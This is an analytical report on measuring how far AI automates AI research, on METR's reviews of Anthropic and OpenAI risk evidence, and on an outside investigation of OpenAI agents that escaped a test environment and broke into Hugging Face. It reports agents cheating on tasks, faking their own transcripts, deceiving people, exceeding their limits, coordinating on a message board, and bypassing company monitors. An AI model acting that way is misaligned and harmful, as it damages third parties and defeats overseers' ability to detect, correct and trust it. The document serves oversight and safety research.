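In September, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the research AI does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

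Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. The company used its own models to do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

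Distinguishing "collaborates" from "leads" takes judgment, so a small bias in the rater could change the result considerably. If Claude led 15% of the work in August and collaborated on another 76%, a rater that wrongly classified one in seven of the collaborative tasks as led by Claude would produce a figure of 26%. The low February figure is some evidence against such a bias. If Claude was already collaborating on much of the work then, the same rater would have produced a figure far above 1%. This assumes that Anthropic used the same rater and the same kind of records both times.

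The index also depends on how Anthropic counts the work. If Claude leads nine one-hour coding tasks in a project and a researcher spends 36 hours deciding what to build, Claude leads 90% of the tasks but only 20% of the hours. To reproduce the index, an outsider would need the work records, the list of tasks and their weights, the instructions given to the rating model, and the exact version of that model. Human ratings of a random sample of tasks would help most, because they would show how often people's ratings differ from the model's.

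Even an accurate index would not show how much faster research has become. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time, and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. That is less than the factor of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The two figures are compatible because Claude probably also speeds up the work on which it only collaborates, but the index doesn't measure this. METR similarly thought that Anthropic's February risk report had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The absence of AL5 work is therefore not strong evidence that research is still progressing at its old pace.

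### Agents, monitors and safety spending

Anthropic published several other internal figures with the index. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked all their actions in advance and blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions over the month, or about one in 47,000. Another system, which reviews activity afterwards, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of the most serious cases reached a person.

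These numbers give outsiders a useful sense of scale and show how heavily Anthropic relies on automated review, since people see only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. But a low rate of blocked actions could mean either that the agents rarely do anything harmful or that the monitor misses a lot. To find out which, someone has to plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor catches, much as researchers planted problems in models to measure detection power.

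Anthropic also estimated that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work, or 12% when counting only AI-driven research. Both figures come from a single week in July, so readers can't tell whether that week was typical. Anthropic considers the estimates conservative and points out that some safety research needs a lot of human expertise but little computing power.

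### Checking and gaming the measures

Log-perplexity is much easier to check than the index, at least in principle. Any competent outsider with the test code and each base model's probabilities should get the same number. They wouldn't need the model's weights, because the company could run the model on its own servers and return the probabilities. They would still need a way to confirm that the company had run its best base model and not an older one.

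Checking the index requires much broader access, and the records behind it probably contain trade secrets and private conversations between staff. METR's employee-like access to Anthropic might let it rate a sample of tasks itself. It could then confirm that the method is reasonable, but it might not reproduce the exact figure, because two careful people might disagree about who led a task.

A company's incentives also depend on how others use its scores. Today a company may want a low log-perplexity because it looks impressive, but under an agreed limit on how low the score could go, a company near that limit would prefer a higher score. It could leave material that resembles the test out of its training data, or put more effort into the later stages of training, which the measure doesn't capture. A tester could make it harder to exclude such material by keeping the test text secret and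 varied, but only tests of the finished model would reveal the effects of the later training.

The index could be wrong in either direction too. A company benefits from a high figure if it sells AI for research, and from a low one if it wants to avoid regulation. It could change the figure by dividing projects into tasks differently, and readers probably wouldn't notice. Publishing the method in advance and keeping it fixed would help, even if the method had flaws, because outsiders learn most from the trend.

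### Other measures researchers want

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider set of measures for companies and third parties to track. The measures are meant to show whether automation speeds up AI capabilities more than safety research, and whether people can still oversee AI R&D as it accelerates. Existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not be enough to answer either question.

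One of the measures is the capital share of research spending, the fraction that goes to things such as computing power rather than people. This share should rise if AI replaces researchers' work, but it would also rise if a company bought more chips for larger training runs, so a rise alone doesn't show that AI is replacing researchers' work. But the share is easier to verify than a rating based on Slack messages, because financial auditors already examine company spending.

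Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking how researchers spend their time. A shift from coding to supervision would support the trend in Anthropic's index without relying on Claude's ratings. A company could survey its staff, but METR's earlier research found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to similar surveys. Work logs might be more accurate, though staff could reasonably object to such close monitoring.

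Another proposed measure is the number of incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. This bears more directly on safety than log-perplexity or the automation index, neither of which covers such incidents. The count would need careful interpretation, because a company that improved its monitoring would probably find more incidents and could appear more dangerous than a competitor that did little monitoring.

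## Outside reviewers who read unpublished risk evidence

To check a figure like the automation index, an outsider has to read the company's unpublished records. METR read such records several times in 2025 and 2026. How informative its conclusions are depends on what the company showed it, what the company asked it to judge, and who could change the text before publication.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

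In 2025 OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and retrain. Once people have the weights, OpenAI can't block harmful requests or take the model back, so before the release it fine-tuned the model for biological, chemical and cybersecurity tasks, as a malicious user might. It did this to test whether the model would reach the "High" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities.

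OpenAI asked METR and other outside reviewers to criticise the method. It gave them a draft paper, details of the fine-tuning data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of another model, o4-mini, after the same kind of fine-tuning. The draft's preliminary results also came from o4-mini. The reviewers met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions, and OpenAI took the reviewers' advice into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss.

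OpenAI required each of the reviewers' recommendations to suggest extra tests or better ways of bringing out dangerous abilities, to concern catastrophic risk, and to be feasible within 14 business days with data OpenAI could get. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several were about ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in biology protocols. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three of its four biology tests, so an error in ProtocolQA could easily affect whether a model counted as High. An earlier version had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models.

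OpenAI reports in its model card that it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, but the totals in METR's table add up to eight. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of the seven recommendations on bringing out abilities, but only two of the six on extra tests. It carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the other, which asked for clear criteria for rating a model High.

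OpenAI first answered that it decides through a holistic process that weighs test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risk in advance, but it did not share them or the reasons for them. METR recognised that fixed thresholds are awkward when a company keeps adding tests. It suggested that a company could update them regularly, as long as it shows the new ones to the public or to outside reviewers before each evaluation. Without seeing the thresholds, METR could tell that OpenAI's tests had improved but not what result would have made OpenAI treat the model as High.

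METR's conclusion was therefore narrow. It believed that OpenAI had at least partly addressed every urgent recommendation. OpenAI had not asked it to judge the model's overall abilities, the merits of releasing the weights, or whether the reasons for the thresholds were valid. The threat model also left out people with more resources, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then releases its own version. A reader of the model card could easily take METR's review of the tests as approval of the release, which METR never gave.

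OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR kept its conclusions but, at OpenAI's request, removed a passage in its discussion of the thresholds that referred to differences between the published paper and the earlier draft. OpenAI considers such drafts confidential. Most organisations would want to protect their drafts, but the rule also prevents readers from learning what changed on the point METR was still worried about.

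### Anthropic's first sabotage report

METR saw much more when Anthropic asked it to review a complete argument about risk. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of misaligned actions (ones that serve aims the developer did not intend) that contribute to a catastrophe. The report works through nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It also claims more generally that Claude Opus 4 is unreliable at long, complex tasks, cannot reliably hide its reasoning during them, and is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

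According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report to read, along with a critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from the company's alignment tests, and the internal evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy. The review took about two months, with questions and answers in a shared Slack channel.

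METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability and that METR had enough access to get roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen internally. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, since they might notice a false one. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. By the time it published, METR had managed to interview only one. It found no substantial inconsistencies, but one person can't know everything a large company did in training.

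Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because training that penalises certain thoughts can teach a model to stop writing them down while still acting on them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR attributed the original answer to miscommunication within the company.

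METR then used this information to challenge Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning. It argued that a model might not need to write anything down to hide a simple misaligned motive, especially if training had discouraged it from mentioning such motives. METR therefore only "mostly" agreed with the claim, but it still thought hidden misalignment unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

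Anthropic also invited METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR considered what kind of information Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. The redactions were fairly small and covered details such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ across generations. METR agreed that this information was commercially sensitive or open to misuse. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, so readers can be more confident that the rest of the text is complete.

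Some redactions mattered to METR's conclusions. They concerned the differences between Opus 4 and its successor Opus 4.1, and how much more "effective compute" had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Effective compute is the computing power that a model's performance would have required if training methods had stayed the same. METR concluded that Anthropic's argument also applied to Opus 4.1, and said this conclusion relied on redacted information. METR could not directly verify the effective compute estimates. At METR's suggestion, the public report at least says that Anthropic shared this evidence with its reviewer.

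METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low for both models, and very low for Anthropic's own use of Opus 4. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text under their nondisclosure agreement but made no changes. The published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. An earlier version listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and Anthropic addressed many of these before publication.

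### Reviewing an argument and making one

METR warned at the time that a review like this differs from an independent assessment. Anthropic had chosen the nine routes to harm, gathered the evidence and written the argument, and METR then looked for weak points. A reviewer in this position can show that a step in the argument fails, but is less likely to notice a danger or test that the company left out. An evaluator who builds a case from the start can consider different threats and use different methods.

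One of METR's criticisms shows how much a reviewer depends on the company's account. Anthropic had rated how complex a model's actions would have to be to sabotage safety research or poison training data, but had not explained how it arrived at the ratings. That complexity depends heavily on Anthropic's own precautions, so METR would have needed to study those precautions itself to supply the missing explanation.

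METR also said that it had to assume many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith, and that its methods would not work against a company trying to game the review. This is a serious limitation, but such reviews also have advantages, because company staff know where the relevant evidence is and a written argument commits the company to claims that others can later test.

### Two more reviews in 2026

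METR reviewed two more Anthropic documents in the first half of 2026: a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and a section of the company's February risk report about the danger that the same model might automate research and development (R&D). The table compares these reviews with the 2025 review.

| | Sabotage report, October 2025 | Sabotage report, March 2026 | R&D section, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
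| Unpublished evidence | Full text, internal review, test samples, answers to a checklist | Full text, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal review, survey questions, some results of monitoring for faster AI research |
| Anthropic's power over METR's text | Review before publication | Redactions and a general veto | Redactions and a general veto |
| Changes from that review | None | One minor issue reworded | None |
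| METR's view of the argument | Mostly adequate | Several weak subclaims | Evidence inadequate |
| METR's view of the risk | Low | Very low but not negligible | Very low |

METR kept agreeing with the conclusions but became more critical of the arguments. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR mainly doubted whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. It expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial. It had also seen the model misbehave in its own time-horizon measurements, where it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in quite the same way. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests.

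METR said it was more confident that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anyone can see that kind of evidence, but only after a company has released the model. It therefore can't help anyone decide whether to release the model, and for a more dangerous model it could come too late.

METR changed its mind on several points after receiving private answers from Anthropic. Anthropic had reported a high score for Opus 4.6 on a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the score but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. METR also downgraded one issue from significant to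 minor after Anthropic shared more results from a scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power.

Other private information weakened Anthropic's case. The company argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to have similar values. METR learned how the scale and training of the two models differed, and concluded that the older model's good behaviour was not strong evidence about the newer one. During Anthropic's review, METR reworded the passage on this to reveal less about the differences. Outside readers can see METR's conclusion but cannot judge whether the differences were large enough to support it.

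The Opus 4.6 report contained five redactions. Anthropic said four protected intellectual property. METR pointed out that one of these passages contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, as Anthropic's label also indicated. Anthropic said the fifth redaction protected public safety, and METR thought the label should also have mentioned the company's operational security. METR also said Anthropic could have published some information from one passage with little harm. None of this greatly affected METR's conclusions, but readers can trust a redaction more when someone has compared its label with the redacted text.

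METR (2026) published two versions of this review and recommends the one that covers Anthropic's report as METR first received it. Anthropic revised its report in response to the criticism, which let METR remove two significant issues and six minor ones from the second version. If METR had published only that version, readers would have seen a better argument but learned less about how well Anthropic had assessed the risk before anyone outside the company checked its work.

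### A missing answer in a staff survey

Both 2026 reviews discuss an internal survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic used it as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none of the participants believed this was possible. But according to the system card, three participants had at first said it was likely, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

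In its March review, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers to no, and worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. For the May review, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. It then emerged that one of the five had never directly answered the question. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic explained that this person had clearly been answering something different. METR considered it inaccurate to count the missing response as a no and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

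Nobody outside Anthropic could have found this mistake from the published documents. METR missed it in March, even though it had read the unredacted sabotage report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It found the mistake only after it had closer access to the original survey responses, which is a good reason to show reviewers the underlying data as well as the company's full summary.

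The miscount involved only one person. The survey's design was a bigger problem, because the most negative answer, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50%. Fifteen employees who each estimated a 40% chance would have produced the same result as fifteen who each estimated 1%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that the model was automating an important field of research. Anthropic's private evidence also helped, but METR did not think it was enough on its own.

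### The Frontier Risk Report

The Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, went much further in that direction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models with access to the chain of thought, and gave it non-public information, such as how their staff used AI agents. METR chose the question and built the argument itself. It looked at whether agents might intentionally cause harm within an AI company, so the report leaves out dangers such as criminals using the models to write malware.

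METR first wrote a private report for each company, based on its tests and analysis. A company could then keep a piece of its non-public evidence out of the published version but could not rewrite METR's conclusions.

METR mainly examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", which its *Progress Report* (2026) defines as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR grouped its six key findings under means, motive and opportunity.

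On means, METR found that agents were doing a significant amount of engineering work at the companies. They could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, mainly where their progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, for example, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. METR based these findings on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and information from the companies about their own use of agents.

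For evidence about agents' motives, METR relied more on real incidents than on benchmarks of a model's tendency to misbehave or artificial demonstrations of misalignment, to which it gave little weight. It collected incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies, and its own evaluations. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user wanted and how much the agent had tried to conceal. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

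On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many harmful actions but varied in quality and could be bypassed. Part of this evidence came from the METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitors from inside the company. METR did not describe an equivalent exercise at the other three companies, so this part applies most directly to Anthropic.

METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. These findings contradict the idea that rogue agents are purely hypothetical, but also indicate that there was probably a limit to the damage they could have done at that time.

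That limit may not have lasted long, because the report describes February and March 2026, and METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months. METR wants to repeat such assessments at regular intervals, which it considers more promising than the usual practice of assessing a single model at release. This makes sense for the risk it was studying, because a company's staff can use a model heavily for months before the public gets it.

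METR also depended on the companies to notice and report incidents. Transluce later found evidence of hacking attempts by OpenAI's agents going back to March, within the period the report covers. Even an open company can't tell an evaluator about an attempt it hasn't noticed. An evaluator who can search the logs relies less on the company to detect incidents, which is one reason METR later asked for more access in its incident investigation and its work within companies.

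### A conclusion that required secret design details

METR could not have written one part of the Frontier Risk Report without unpublished evidence. METR thought that monitoring the models' reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks. This depended on how the companies had designed their models.

In a standard language model, each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so the model can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it writes something. To reason for longer, it has to write down its intermediate results and read them back, and a monitor can read them too. A company could instead design a model that loops through its internal calculations many times before it writes a word. Such a model might work out a long plan that never appears in its chain of thought.

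A researcher with a paid account can't reliably tell which kind of model is producing the text, but can test how well the model performs without written reasoning, as METR did on four benchmarks. A poor result may mean only that the model did not use its full ability or that the tests did not suit it. The companies gave METR information about their models' architecture, which let it reach the stronger conclusion that none of their most capable models could carry out long chains of sequential reasoning without the chain of thought.

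Companies have a good reason to keep design details secret, since competitors could copy a successful design. METR could tell the public what the design implied for safety without describing it. When a safety question has a fairly clear answer that depends on a trade secret, an outside reviewer can give the public much of the benefit of disclosure with much less harm to the company.

Even with this conclusion, some of the chain of thought may be dishonest. METR had argued in 2025 that a simple misaligned motive might not need any written reasoning. METR also relied on statements from the companies that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Anthropic gave a mistaken answer to a closely related question in 2025, apparently in good faith. Reviewers should treat such statements as weaker evidence than information about architecture, because the statements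 depend on what the people answering know about a long and complicated training process.

### Why readers should trust the reviewers

Readers have to rely more on a reviewer when redactions cover the main reasons for its conclusions. In the March 2026 review, METR said that redacted information had little influence on its conclusions. By November that had changed. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data for its report on the speed of AI development. But Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

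The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index and includes models the company had not released. Outsiders could see these figures, but they could not run the unreleased models or read the full explanation of why progress had sped up.

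Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. This is a strong reason to withhold the methods. It is less clearly a reason to withhold every finding about what might slow progress down, and the public can't judge that without seeing the findings.

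The main objection to this approach is that the reviewers depend on the companies. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by someone who works with the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluators are subordinate to AI companies because they need access to the companies' models, and that they meanwhile help with the companies' public relations. It also argues that companies ought to show that their work is safe, but that evaluators have reversed this burden of proof, so companies may carry on until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous. The author knew of no case in which an outside evaluation had forced a company to delay a model's release.

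Commenters on the essay disagreed with parts of this. One pointed out that the European Union, California and New York have passed AI laws, and that evaluators often helped pass them. Another argued that legislators can more easily require outside evaluation if competent evaluators already exist. But one commenter shared the worry about independence for a different reason, saying that evaluators and company staff belong to the same social circles and tend to see the world in similar ways, which conflict-of-interest rules can't do much about.

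METR's reply is mostly about its funding. It is funded by donations and has not accepted money from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and says it discloses any conflicts of interest that it can't remove. METR's *Featured Research* adds that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, though the companies do give it large amounts of free model use. These funding rules largely address the worry that METR might soften a report to get paid, but METR still needs access, and could not have written any of the reports above without it.

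METR's published work is better evidence of its independence. METR told readers that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that the company had misreported a survey. It also reported that agents inside AI companies could plausibly go rogue, which was unflattering to all four companies. A reviewer that only wanted to please its hosts would probably have left these things out. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in all three of its reviews of the company's risk reports, so those reviews don't show what would happen if METR decided that a model was dangerous while the company could veto publication.

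In 2026 Anthropic had such a veto over the two reviews, but it allowed METR to say publicly that each review was under way, which limits the harm a veto can do. In the invented example of 1,000 models, 45 bad models passed as clean because the companies removed the findings against them. If readers could see that 45 reviews had started and never appeared, they could exclude those models, and the chance that a model with a clean report had a hidden problem would stay at 1.1% instead of rising to 5.8%. METR wanted future agreements to cover only redactions, as Anthropic's October 2026 scheme later did.

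A company can also avoid an unwelcome review by not asking for one. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not. He thought it should at least request one for the next report.

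## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, investigated what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. This differed from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which it judged arguments about what a model might do.

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. It had switched off some safeguards to see what its models could do at their best, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

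Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to trace the attack to its own agents, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed their role on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had detected, stopped and disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

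### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let the investigators in voluntarily, while its own inquiry was still under way. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack did not trigger California's mandatory reporting rules. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

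Each return visit gave them more time or more records, and what they could conclude changed a lot:

| Visit | Records | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and 150,000 entries from the agents' message board; then about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, the last of them late on the final day | Too little for confident conclusions |
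| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts and the full message board, with more time to read them | How agents reasoned about ethics and what kinds of messages they sent, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts, most of which came from a simple search for agents that had used the board | The order of events, the agents' main joint projects, and the fact that some agents had faked parts of their own transcripts |

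During the second visit, the investigators checked how much activity they were missing by trying to trace a random sample of messages from the board to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI later repeated the check on a larger sample and found that the 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, covered only about 30% of the activity.

For the final set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that sent them, and probably identified the agent behind six more. METR concludes that the agents in this set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. That is slightly too confident, because with one miss in a sample of 100 the true figure could be about 95%, but it is certainly higher than the earlier 30%.

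The investigation could easily have stopped earlier. On 3 August the investigators told OpenAI that they were happy to publish with the smaller set of records as long as they described the gaps. OpenAI accepted, because assembling the complete records would take a long time. It changed its mind after the check showed how much was missing. If it hadn't, the published report would have left out the faked transcripts, because an earlier search for deception had missed them.

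### No access to the main model

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest ran on Sol. The investigators could query Sol but not the research model. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

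This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant the investigators couldn't send the main model any prompts. They had the raw chain of thought from more than a thousand internal runs, so they could read what agents wrote about their reasons, but they couldn't test those reasons by changing the circumstances. For example, they couldn't give the model only solvable tasks and see whether it still joined in. OpenAI could have run a short list of such tests for them later in a secure environment, without giving them access to the model, although that would have taken staff time during an emergency.

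The investigators also had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They had to ask for each dataset, so they depended on OpenAI's staff to find the right records. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and describe them as forthcoming.

### AI agents as readers

Nobody could have read all the records in six days. Many of the transcripts run to several million tokens. If the average were only one million, a person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 36 years of full-time work to read 1,300 transcripts.

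The investigators therefore had AI agents, mostly running on Sol, search the transcripts and write up what they found. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. They caught some serious mistakes. One agent had left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also ran twelve searches of the whole dataset for particular kinds of behaviour, but had no time to read much of the output from three of them, including one on how agents evaded security checks.

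Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had sent Hugging Face a malicious code change with an innocent description, and Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR warns that the report's anecdotes may therefore describe the agents too charitably or exaggerate how well they coordinated.

A further problem is that copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that Sol lied in its analysis, but doubt they would have noticed if it had. A model from another company would have been a useful check, at least on a sample, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its most sensitive transcripts. People could make the same check on a smaller scale by reading a random sample of runs before seeing Sol's summary.

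These problems have less effect on the reported size of the message board, which is a simple count. The number of agents that attacked Hugging Face depends on how Sol classified their behaviour. Claims that something was absent, such as sophisticated attempts to deceive people, are reliable only if Sol would have recognised it.

### Seven questions

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions before the work began. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. These six were close to questions METR had already proposed for such cases. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour.

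The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its response, its planned fixes and the full extent of the security breach. It also excluded three questions that were in METR's earlier proposal: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

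A narrow scope made sense for a visit planned to last two days, because three people could not have audited OpenAI's security and training methods in that time. But the excluded subjects matter most for predicting the next incident, and OpenAI did not widen the scope when it extended the visit.

### Redactions and edits

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the research model was trained and used, and some figures on the size of the experiments.

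The report marks where these removals occur. A statement on its first page says that, apart from these, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. The paraphrases are less informative than the original text, partly because the investigators were unsure what some passages meant and readers can't compare the two versions.

OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and in response the investigators corrected errors and edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stand by their conclusions, but write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. Because outsiders can't see the earlier drafts, readers have good reason to trust the report's figures more than its wording.

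The investigators don't seem to have wanted to play down the attack, though. Cotra called it a major warning shot in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence.

METR considers the exercise an excellent precedent and praises OpenAI for sharing so much data so early. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, criticises OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wants investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. These views are compatible, because OpenAI shared transcripts generously but kept tight control over the questions and the text.

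*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes terms between the two. The company would have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected the conclusions. The August report fully meets only the last of these conditions.

### Two reports on one attack

OpenAI and the investigators published their reports on the same day. OpenAI's report used the investigators' findings, but the investigators had not seen it or agreed to check it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report has 37 pages and the investigators' has 91.

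| Subject | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Mostly 7 to 13 July | April to late July |
| Scale | About 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 in the attack | The systems and data that agents reached |
| Main motive | To learn how the benchmark's scorer worked | To find solutions to the tasks |
| Faked transcripts | At least 96, all small tests | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders and monitors see |
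| Attempts to deceive people | Rare and weak | Little evidence |
| Earlier warnings | One transcript from June | Alerts and staff decisions from May onwards |
| Causes in training | Out of scope | Cheating and related behaviour increased during training |
| Fixes | Out of scope | New security, monitoring, training and response plans |

The reports agree that the research model led the attack, that the message board was central to it, and that tasks with no legitimate solution pushed agents towards cheating. They differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face.

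METR found that within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer for any of their tasks. They didn't submit these answers because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that records of other runs on Hugging Face would show them how to fool the scorer. OpenAI, by contrast, presents the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. Fortune (2026) gave a similar explanation in July, in an article about Hugging Face's own technical account.

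They were mistaken. OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, so they could have had full marks on the first day without attacking anyone.

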